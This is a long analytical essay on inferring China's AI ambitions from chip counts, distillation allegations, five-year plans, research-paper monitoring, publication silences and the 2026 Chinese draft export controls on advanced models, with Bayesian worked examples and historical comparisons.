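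A good count of DeepSeek's chips would have identified a serious laboratory, but few people in Washington were looking. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece, points out that Chinese media had been describing the company's pursuit of AGI since 2023, and that some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. The piece acknowledges that DeepSeek is easier to pick out in hindsight, since China has many ambitious startups, but anyone who could read Chinese could have learned the company's aim from a magazine.

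The gap between American and Chinese models has varied more than the two countries' chip supplies would suggest. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Chinese companies had far less compute throughout that period. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

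### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, is one reason Chinese laboratories may get more from their chips than a count would indicate. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a project in which researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI reasoning model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to improve a model made by Alibaba. OpenAI had already paid for the computing behind those answers, so estimates of China's compute do not include it.

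On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported. Moonshot AI allegedly used 18 American models, and the companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and intermediaries to avoid detection. Anthropic has blamed four Chinese companies for at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP.

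Distillation is a well-established practice, but its importance is disputed. An American official told Reuters that the U.S. government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) thought it unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor, but she testified in April, before most of Anthropic's figures became public. SCSP, which is alarmed by distillation, concedes that benchmark scores alone can't separate its effects from domestic progress.

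The volume of text doesn't settle the question either. The agencies counted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Even 100 billion would be less than 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. But a small amount of good data can matter a lot in the last stage of training, where a model learns to reason and follow instructions. DeepSeek spent only 5,000 of V3's 2.79 million chip-hours on that stage. If the American official is right, Chinese capability depends heavily on continued access to American models, and a count of Chinese chips would be a poor way to predict it. The chips and the engineers matter more if the two insiders are right.

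### Iran's centrifuges

Iran's nuclear program is a harder test of the argument because inspectors had excellent counts. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, went into the enrichment halls and counted the centrifuges, the spinning machines that concentrate the useful form of uranium. Iran had installed about 3,000 by late 2007 and about 19,000 six years later. The same machines can enrich uranium to between 3 and 5 percent for reactor fuel or to about 90 percent for a bomb.

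In November 2007, while Iran's centrifuge count was climbing, American intelligence agencies finished an estimate called *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*. They judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped designing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not resumed by mid-2007. Two years earlier, they had judged that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons.

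The centrifuge count had nothing to do with the change. American officials told reporters that the agencies had obtained notes of discussions among Iranian military officers, some of whom complained bitterly that their superiors had shut down the design work. Intercepted conversations supported the notes. A separate team examined whether Iran had planted the material.

Critics mostly attacked the definition of "nuclear weapons program." A footnote limited it to weapon design and secret enrichment work, which left out the declared centrifuges, although producing fissile material is usually the slowest part of building a bomb. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told senators in February 2008 that design was probably the least significant part of the program, and that he would have worded the public summary differently. Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister, accepted that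 Iran had stopped in 2003 but thought it had since resumed. The IAEA's 2015 assessment was closer to the American one, finding a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, some activities afterward, and no credible signs of weapons work after 2009.

The argument returned in 2025. In March Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. By June, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked on 13 June, saying that Iran had made progress on weapon components. President Trump said he didn't care what Gabbard had said and that Iran had been very close to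 a bomb, and on 22 June American aircraft struck three nuclear sites. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

Nobody in this dispute seriously contested the size of the stockpile. The enrichment level was better evidence than the number of centrifuges, because power reactors don't need 60 percent uranium. But that level was consistent both with a decision to build a bomb and with a plan to stay close to one, as leverage in negotiations or in case of attack. AI analysts are worse off. They have no inspectors, and nothing in a data center corresponds to enrichment level, because a chip does the same arithmetic whatever the model is for.

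### When hardware is good evidence

A low chip count can rule out a plan. In January 2025 Amodei estimated that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. If that is right, a country with 50,000 chips is not running a serious crash program, whatever its leaders announce. In the worked example, a count at or below expectations would have lowered the estimated probability of a crash program from 10 percent to about 5, because such a count has a probability of 0.2 under a crash program and 0.4 under commercial growth.

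China's case is less clear. Its total of 2.8 million is large enough to leave the possibility open, but more than a third of that is rented abroad and the rest is split among many owners. A plan that needs a million H100-equivalents on one Chinese site is out of reach for now, since the Horinger site has about 81,000. But if the compute needed for a given task keeps falling fourfold a year, a task that takes a million chips today will take 250,000 in a year and about 60,000 in two, so such conclusions need regular updating.

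A sudden change in who uses the chips would reveal more about a program's purpose than the total number of chips. Suppose a government made its cloud companies turn away customers and give most of their capacity to one laboratory. An analyst might give that a probability of 0.3 under a crash program and 0.02 under commercial growth. Because the change is 15 times as likely under a crash program, seeing it would raise a 10 percent estimate that one is underway to more than 60 percent. Satellite images would probably not show the change, because the cooling fans run no matter who is using the servers, but thousands of customers would notice that they could no longer rent any.

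If analysts could establish that a site was built only for an army, that would be strong evidence of military use. Partial links to the military are harder to interpret. In 2025 SCSP and Strider, a private intelligence company, published a report on 207 Chinese AI data centers. They found that key participants in the underwater center off Hainan had ties to the Chinese military and government. They identified the center's work as running DeepSeek-based assistants that could handle about 7,000 conversations a second. If many ordinary Chinese data centers have partners with such ties, the ties do little to distinguish a military data center from a commercial one.

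### Planning against capabilities alone

Some defense planners respond by following an old rule, preparing for what a rival can do and ignoring guesses about what it wants. The rule is sensible because leaders can change their minds in a day, while a data center takes years to build, and because officials lie about their plans. In October 1950, American commanders trusted a reassuring view of China's intentions, and Chinese forces attacked their troops within weeks. An article in Just Security applies similar reasoning to distillation, arguing that Washington should keep American capabilities from reaching Chinese companies because those capabilities could then reach China's army and intelligence services. This argument doesn't depend on what any particular company intends.

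In a September 1967 speech, Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary for most of the 1960s, described the drawbacks of the rule. He recalled that in 1961 the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles but could have built many more. The United States had no evidence that it planned to, but planners could not be sure, so they prepared for the worst plausible case and greatly enlarged their own missile force. McNamara defended the decision, but said that with better information about Soviet plans the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. He also thought the buildup had led the Soviet Union to expand its own forces.

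The rule works even less well for AI, because compute is useful for almost everything. Planning against everything a rival could do with a million chips means planning against cyberattacks, new weapons, mass surveillance and economic defeat at once, and the same list applies to friendly countries with large data centers. A Chinese planner who followed the rule would have more to fear than an American one, since American companies own several times as much compute as China has. That planner could also read Amodei's forecast that America and friendly countries could end up far ahead of everyone else for a long time if China can't get millions of chips. If both governments planned this way, each one's new data centers would give the other a reason to build more.

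This objection has a weakness, because if a rival really is hostile, restraint based on a hopeful reading of its intentions could be a much worse mistake than an unnecessary arms race. How much that matters depends on how a government responds. In April 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. Fixing the flaws in hospital and power-grid software protects against such an attack whoever launches it and threatens nobody, so governments can justify it by what AI can do, without knowing what a rival intends. Cutting off a rival's chips or rushing to build AGI first is likely to provoke a response, so misjudging the rival's intentions would do far more harm in those cases.

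## Reading leadership priorities from plans, speeches and publications

Chinese leaders publish a great deal about what they want from AI, mainly because they have to instruct their own officials. Ministries, provinces, state banks and companies adjust their budgets to each new five-year plan, so false goals meant to fool foreigners would also mislead China's own bureaucracy. A plan is therefore better evidence of intentions than a speech written for a foreign audience, although planners can still leave things out.

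China reads American material at least as closely as the United States reads Chinese material. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a Chinese network that has collected foreign science and technology from public sources since 1958, concentrating on the United States. It puts the network's effort at a hundred to a thousand times the American equivalent.

### How analysts read an official text

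Analysts begin with who issued a text. The Communist Party's leaders set the direction, and the State Council, China's cabinet, turns it into national programs. Ministries, provinces and cities write their own versions. In April 2025 Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, spoke about AI at a study session of the Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior officials. The Politburo had held only one earlier study session on AI, in 2018. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, the specialist Paul Triolo explained that such sessions let Xi show industry and the bureaucracy what he prefers.

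Officials reuse each other's phrases, so analysts look for what changes. Xi called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in 2025, as the Politburo had in 2018, but his description of AI's risks as "unprecedented" was new. Counting words is a cruder version of the same method. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan for 2026 to 2030, against six in the one before. AI has clearly become more important to the planners, though ChatGPT came out between the two plans and almost any government would mention AI more often now. The count also doesn't show what the planners want AI for.

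The verbs help show the leadership's priorities. In the English translation by Euclera, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in computer chips and several other technologies. It will "fully implement" the AI+ initiative (also translated as AI Plus), a program to bring AI into industry, schools, hospitals and public administration. It commits only to "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" and to feasibility studies for very large computing clusters.

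Planners also tend to attach numbers to things they are sure they want. The same plan includes about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power and 500,000 base stations for an improved version of 5G, but its chapter on computing power, algorithms and data has no figure for chips or model capabilities. The State Council's August 2025 instructions on AI+ do set numerical targets, but these are for use, with AI devices and agents expected to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

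Spending is harder to fake than wording, and most of the money in the following measures supports chips, robots and consumer purchases. A new $138 billion national venture capital fund has robots and other "embodied AI" (AI that acts in the physical world) as a key target, according to Chan. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* notes that the government will also subsidize consumers who buy AI-powered devices. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for Chinese products in government purchasing, and some data centers that install Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half.

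Local governments use the term AGI much more freely than the central government. In May 2023 the city of Beijing published measures to promote "general AI". High Capacity, Chan's newsletter, found that the measures use the Chinese terms for AI and AGI almost interchangeably and offer the usual support for computing, data and models. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a national contest in which more than 300 teams competed to find uses for the technology. Some winners could get subsidies worth millions of dollars. A provincial official who wants approval from above has good reason to put a fashionable label on an ordinary subsidy. Local governments similarly raced to build data centers to meet national targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them.

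### Why a missing "AGI" means little

The state news agency Xinhua's 2025 summary of Xi's remarks to the Politburo doesn't mention AGI, as people who doubt that China is racing often point out. Toner noticed that it doesn't mention large language models, generative AI or agents either. At the time, China was regulating generative AI, and its most famous startup, DeepSeek, was known worldwide for its language models. If the omission of language models doesn't show that the Politburo was indifferent to them, the omission of AGI can't show much about its interest in AGI.

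Leaders who wanted AGI might also avoid the word so as not to alarm Washington. Suppose an analyst thinks that leaders racing to AGI would leave the word out of such a summary 70 percent of the time, and leaders mainly interested in factories would do so 95 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74. If the analyst had put the chance of a race at 10 percent, the omission would lower it to about 8 percent.

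The presence of the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* is not much more informative than its absence, because it can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" or as "general-purpose AI", which might only mean a model that can do many different jobs. Hannas and colleagues examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the term refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which may or may not resemble human intelligence, so they use "general AI".

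The date AGI entered Chinese national policy depends on the translation. Trivium China calls the line in the 2026 plan the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but the State Council's 2017 AI plan used the same Chinese characters in a phrase about mathematical models and theory. That phrase can mean either a theory of AGI or a theory of general-purpose models.

### The case that Beijing is racing

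Johnson (2025) makes the fullest case that China's leaders are pursuing AGI in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. The paper traces that pursuit from the 2017 plan to the present. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to enter the uncharted parts of AI's frontier and described the technology as a way to win global competition. In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Triolo also interpreted that speech as describing a race. He thought Chinese leaders probably see falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and he read Xi's call for home-grown chips and software as a response to both that fear and American policy.

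Johnson's best evidence is the institutions. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose task is to build agents with the core mental abilities of humans. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software center in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai announced an AGI research program in fields including robotics, AI for science and brain-inspired systems. These programs have staff, budgets and, in the Beijing institute's case, a mission that fits the American meaning of AGI. The 2026 plan adds a little to this evidence. It contains a promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", which is firmer than its line about exploring pathways, but the promise is in the paragraph on brain science rather than the one on AI.

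Company leaders are much more direct. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes how Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), thinks we can get there. He would first build a brain that understands language and images, then give it hands and feet so it can act on the world and learn from the results.

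Johnson relies on two inferences that are hard to accept. The first equates general-purpose models with AGI. The summary of a June 2025 industry ministry meeting on AI in manufacturing called for coordinating "general large models and industry-specific large models", and Johnson concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. But the summary contrasts general models with specialized ones, so an ordinary chatbot would count as general. The second is that Wu's speech is a sign that the Party-state considers AGI attainable and necessary. Wu runs a company that sells cloud computing, and he benefits if customers and investors believe that AGI is coming.

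### The case for adoption first

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. In this view, they want a general-purpose technology that makes factories, hospitals and laboratories more productive, and they have designed the national programs accordingly. Chan makes the same argument in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), which describes races for efficiency, adoption and use in the physical world, so the two sources count as one opinion. Others reached this view separately. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded from the Politburo summary that China thinks it can win through adoption, and an American Enterprise Institute analysis gave Xi's remarks a similar reading. In September 2025, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* called the story of a race powerful but misleading.

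Loke's most useful evidence is how the government responded after ChatGPT came out. It worked on market reforms and on making computing and data more widely available, when it could have given a few laboratories most of the country's computing power. The 2026 plan continues in that direction, with government-bought computing services, cheaper computing for small firms and more freedom for leading companies to choose their own technical approaches. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, wrote that subsidies make following the state's priorities the cheapest option, but that the state isn't ordering firms to build particular models.

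Chan also compares spending. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in total in 2026, which averages about $160 billion each, nine times as much. This comparison is weaker than it looks because export controls and more limited access to capital would make Chinese companies spend less than their American rivals even if Beijing badly wanted AGI. How the Chinese government spends its own money is better evidence, and the large national fund that Chan cites has robots among its main targets.

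Spending on factory robots doesn't show whether China's planners are pursuing AGI. Many Chinese researchers doubt that bigger language models will lead to AGI, and American Affairs, a policy journal, reports that some of them consider robots and self-driving cars, which learn from the physical world, the best path. Zhang Peng's closed loop is a version of this idea. If these researchers have persuaded the planners, the money for factory robots is also meant to advance AGI. According to the journal, the view that AI is a technology like electricity has more influence on policy. Still, an American analyst who looks only for giant language models might overlook an AGI program built on a different theory.

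*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four describes it best. According to CNAS, AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

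Johanna Costigan, who writes about Chinese technology policy, points out that China's five-year plan mentions general AI while the government's 2026 work report does not. She thinks officials consider it worth pursuing over several years but not urgent in 2026. A Chinese analyst who read the American government's AI Action Plan the same way would find the phrase "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and would have to decide whether it described a program to build AGI or was just a slogan.

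### After GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In June 2026 Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2, the first Chinese model to rank among the top three in the world on a major benchmark (Shen, *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, 2026). Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July and ranked third on tests by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Xinhua, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, 2026). The Wire China wrote that the two releases had shocked people who thought Chinese laboratories weren't trying to reach the frontier. It blamed analysts who had taken Beijing's focus on deployment as proof that China had no interest in AGI.

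The two models discredited the idea that Chinese companies were content to follow. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is the largest open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that cared only about cheap, useful AI would probably have built a smaller model. The March 2026 Brookings article treated Chinese companies' interest in AGI as an exception, a view that now looks less convincing.

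Chan's other expectations held up better. He forecast that Chinese developers would keep trailing in compute and compensate with efficiency and open release. Moonshot said that K3 used compute about two and a half times as efficiently as its previous model, then published K3's weights and charged a third of the price of Anthropic's model. The lead didn't disappear either. In July, Shen (2026) reported analysts' predictions that K3 could narrow the gap to weeks, in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, but by late November Ahmed was reporting that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

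Johnson predicted in October 2025 that Beijing would set more prescriptive targets for compute, model capability and agents, and later start national programs that treated large models as operating systems for the economy. The plan published the following March partly matches this prediction. It encourages work on agents, and calls for a system to evaluate what models can do and a national network to monitor and schedule computing power. But it does not include the compute and capability targets Johnson predicted.

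Neither side's forecasts depended on whether Beijing itself wanted AGI, so the models couldn't be used to answer that question. Ambitious founders would have built Moonshot's K3 with or without a national AGI program. On 17 July, the day Moonshot announced K3, China's economic planning agency published an action plan on international AI cooperation. *从追赶到“摸高”，中国大模型的AGI征途* (Zhang, 2026), a Beijing newspaper article on the "AGI journey" of Chinese models, lists the plan's eight headings, which include data, affordable computing, open source, training and safety, but not AGI. Xinhua's article described K3 as a way to bring advanced AI to poorer countries.

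Evidence that the state is racing to build AGI would have to come from the state. If the next work report listed AGI as a task for the year, or the planners moved from studying very large clusters to building one for a particular laboratory, the 10 percent estimate in the earlier example should rise a good deal. A third private-company model near the top of a ranking would hardly change it.

### A watchboard for research papers

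Researchers write scientific papers, another kind of public text, mostly for other researchers. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to use such papers to build a warning system for Chinese progress toward general AI.

The study sorted the research into three paths: ordinary machine learning, which includes language models; brain-inspired AI, which tries to copy how brains work; and brain-computer interfaces, which connect people to machines. It described about 30 organizations on these paths, from Baidu's research arm to university hospitals. It added Chinese speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and people who had published articles in CNKI, China's main database of academic journals. The resulting database of people and institutions let an analyst see who wrote papers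 with whom.

The "watchboard" was supposed to run on top of this database. Hannas and colleagues listed general signs of progress, research areas that might cause problems, and keywords in Chinese and English, which they expected to stay between 100 and 200 terms. Software regularly searches for the keywords in the database, a large collection of scholarly literature and the internet, and alerts an analyst to any matches. Deciding what to watch for was difficult because nuclear programs have well-known stages, but there is no agreement on what general AI is or which steps lead to it. The board could show who was working on what in China, but it could not measure how close anyone was to general AI.

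Searches in 2021 had one success, at Xiamen University. An earlier international survey had removed the university's AGI program from its list after the program ended in 2011, but the searches found a new AI institute there and researchers who were again writing about AGI. They also found joint papers with China's large technology companies, including 93 with Tencent and 46 with Huawei. Hannas and colleagues caution that the joint papers prove only that a network exists. They didn't find a major AGI project, though they thought the university was moving back toward the field.

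The team was slow to recognize Wuhan as a center of AI research. When it ranked Chinese institutions by the number of AI papers in CNKI, Wuhan University's School of Information Management came second for 2020, with 1,249, and two other Wuhan universities were in the top 20. This surprised people who had followed Chinese AI for years, although the school had been first in 2015. The team had also seen that the national science foundation had given one Wuhan scientist $10.2 million to map brains, but dismissed the grant as an outlier. It was larger than the combined total of the 69 ordinary grants for related work that the team had found for 2018. The team also missed the opening of a large AI computing center in the city in May 2021.

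A chip count helps show how much they had missed. A later CSET study reported that Wuhan's computing centers and networks were expected to reach 30 exaflops in 2025. If this refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese figures for AI centers usually do, it equals roughly 30,000 H100s, well under half of what Epoch AI estimates for Horinger. Wuhan mattered, but they had not missed a program that could rival the largest laboratories.

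Paper counts measure how much researchers publish on topics that match the search terms. A paper on a library catalog that uses AI adds as much to the count as one on a new way to train models, which may be part of the reason a school of information management ranked so high. All 20 institutions in the CNKI ranking were universities, because companies publish their best work in English, on their own websites or not at all. A search built on known institutes and scientists can also easily miss newcomers. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot AI didn't exist until 2023. The papers did show the general direction, since experts who later read the Chinese scientific literature for CSET agreed that it supported China's public claim to be working toward AGI. But CSET's researchers called their follow-up work a "one-shot" effort and wrote that the United States still lacked the means to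 follow Chinese AI in enough detail.

### When the papers stop

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. In 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant near Voronezh, Flerov searched the foreign journals in the university library for responses to the discovery. He found none. He also noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, and that the leading scientists in the field had stopped publishing on it. He concluded from these gaps that the Americans must be working on a bomb in secret, and that April he wrote to Stalin to say so and to argue that the Soviet Union had to start too.

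Flerov was right, and he had several reasons to trust the inference. Fission had been the most exciting subject in physics in 1939 and had produced a stream of new papers, so its disappearance was striking. The same journals were still publishing other kinds of physics, which ruled out a general ban. The missing authors were the people a bomb project would have needed. Many American physicists had also left their usual research to work on radar during the war, but that would have reduced publication across all of physics.

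In the summer of 1940, when American fission papers first stopped appearing, it would have been premature to infer that the United States was building a bomb. American physicists had agreed to withhold their research because they feared that Germany would use it. A reader could have inferred that they considered fission dangerous, but the government's uranium work was tiny, and Roosevelt didn't approve a serious effort until late 1941. Stalin also had better evidence than the journals. Soviet agents had obtained a secret British report on a uranium bomb in the autumn of 1941, and historians doubt that the physicist Georgy Flerov's letter about the missing papers was enough to persuade Stalin to start a program in September 1942.

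AI laboratories usually withhold technical details for commercial reasons. In 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that omitted the model's size, hardware and training method, and cited competition and safety as the reasons. OpenAI was protecting a product, not hiding a secret government project like the one the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred in 1942 when American fission research disappeared from journals. American companies now withhold so much that further silence from them would reveal very little.

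Chinese laboratories still publish a lot, so it would be more informative if they stopped. Moonshot released K3's weights, a technical report and some of its training software. Suppose Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing and their best-known researchers stopped appearing at conferences, while other Chinese laboratories carried on as before. An analyst might give this a 40 percent chance if the state had drawn them into a secret project, and a 5 percent chance if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 8, which would raise the estimated chance of such a project from 10 percent to 47 percent.

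Ordinary business reasons could explain much of the same silence. Zhipu AI went public in January 2026, and investors may not want a company to give away its best work. If Moonshot and DeepSeek had also just gone public, the analyst might raise the 5 percent to 30. The ratio would then fall to 1.3, and the estimate would reach only 13 percent.

If Beijing ordered every laboratory to stop publishing, each would go quiet whether or not it had joined a secret project. The silence would then be nearly useless as evidence, and the analyst's estimate for Moonshot and DeepSeek would stay at about 10 percent. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, laboratory leaders reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), though other reports suggested that Beijing was considering limits on exporting the best ones. Limits on foreign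 access can also make research seem to stop. In 2023 CNKI, a Chinese academic database, cut off foreign readers from some of its collections, including dissertations, so a subject that disappears from a foreign analyst's search may still be active in China.

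## Deployment intent: release, restriction and military use

A company that has finished training a model can publish its weights for anyone to download, sell access to it over the internet, keep it inside the laboratory, or give it to the armed forces or security services. The company's *deployment intent* is its choice among these options, though a government may overrule that choice.

The same chips and model can be used for public release, paid access, restricted use or military use. A trained model is a file of numbers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, so at one byte each it takes up 2.8 terabytes and fits on a hard drive. Moonshot could put one copy on a public website and give another to an army, and the servers that answer paying customers could run either copy. Companies often combine these options. Alibaba, for example, publishes some of its models and keeps others closed.

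### The dispute over access to Chinese models

The events of July to October 2026 show how hard it is to read a government's plans for its companies' models. They began with a Reuters story of 8 July, which ran in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Three people familiar with the discussions said Chinese officials had spent the past month talking to top technology firms about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The commerce ministry led the meetings, which Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI attended. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear when or whether they would take effect.

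Reuters also found a hint of what the limits might look like. In May, Chinese legal experts had discussed a tiered system for open-source AI. Developers would file a notice for basic tools and undergo a security review for more advanced ones. The most sensitive models could not be published, or could be used only in China.

Nine days after the Reuters story, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference opened in Shanghai. Alvin Wang Graylin, one of the visitors whose impressions Asia Society published, heard laboratory leaders say that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing their model weights. They said Alibaba had kept certain models closed for business reasons. To reconcile this with the Reuters story, Graylin suggested that the laboratories might not yet know about the plan, that officials might disagree about it, or that the limits might be narrower than a general move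 to closed models.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the controls did not target any particular country and were meant to keep AI under human control. Many of the details come from a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a WeChat account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Stan (2026) summarized the post in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.

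| Treatment under the draft | What it covers |
|---|---|
| No control | Access through websites, apps and APIs (connections that let a customer's software use a model remotely); technology already in the public domain |
| Automatic license | Open-source releases; restricted models on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad |
| Restriction | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more than 2 trillion parameters, or among the world's ten most capable; models trained on "important data"; agents above a set level of performance |
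| Ban | Models trained on "core data"; agents built mainly for defense, core government work or critical infrastructure |

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A customer in Brazil who installs a Chinese model on a server in São Paulo receives the technology, while one who queries the model over the internet receives only its answers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) noted that this could let Chinese developers keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight of what leaves the country.

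The thresholds are within reach of Chinese companies. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit formats common in training. If all of Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents worked on one model, and a third of their peak speed went into useful training, they would pass 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks, so a single large Chinese site could produce a restricted model. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth as many operations.

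Late on 22 October, *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), from the Shanghai business news service 第一财经, reported Yuyuan Tantian's announcement that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the new system and could release models openly and license them abroad. Exporters must register as an interim step until the final rules come into force. MiniMax's registration covers some recent and forthcoming models, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) noted that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so this was not the first time the company could operate abroad.

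### Who was right

Reuters' sources were right that the commerce ministry was preparing limits focused on the most advanced models. They were also right that the limits would mainly affect future models, because the draft exempts technology that is already public. The legal experts' scheme from May was close to the draft too. However, the draft leaves online access alone and licenses open releases automatically, whereas someone who read only the July headline would have expected foreigners to lose access to the best Chinese models.

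The laboratory leaders were right too, in that two leading companies could still publish their weights in October. They also had a reason to reassure foreigners. Graylin reported that Chinese customers pay little for text models and that a growing share of the laboratories' revenue comes from abroad, so talk of export limits could cost them business. Kristy Loke, whose essay Asia Society published alongside Graylin's, expected Beijing to prohibit clear misuse, sort other models by risk and avoid a blanket ban, and the draft looks a lot like what she expected.

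Of Graylin's three explanations, a narrow restriction fits the draft best. Ignorance is less convincing, because three large developers attended the talks and the ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft, though leaders of other laboratories may still have heard nothing by July. Disagreement among officials is hard to test, because a rule that restricts the strongest models and then automatically licenses their open release could be a compromise between two camps or simply what one ministry wanted.

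The registrations are better evidence of Beijing's intentions than the conversations in Shanghai. Suppose that on 16 October an analyst saw a 40 percent chance that the government intended to end open releases of the best Chinese models. A government with that intention would probably not let two leading companies register open releases within a week, so the analyst puts the probability of the registrations at 15 percent if the government has that intention and 60 percent if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, which lowers the estimate from 40 percent to about 14 percent.

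There are reasons not to go much lower. A state-affiliated account announced the registrations just when foreign developers were worried, and MiniMax's registration covers only some of its models. Even if licenses are automatic, companies must still apply for them, so the ministry will learn about releases of restricted models and could later start refusing licenses. A harder test will come when Moonshot or Alibaba tries to publish its next model with more than 2 trillion parameters.

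Even if China keeps its models open, analysts will disagree about why. Loke thinks Chinese leaders believe that AI has enough benefits for everyone and that openness will spread them. The laboratory leaders in Shanghai gave mainly commercial reasons. In a joint report on 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees described a plan to make other countries dependent. The House Select Committee on China announced the report as *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

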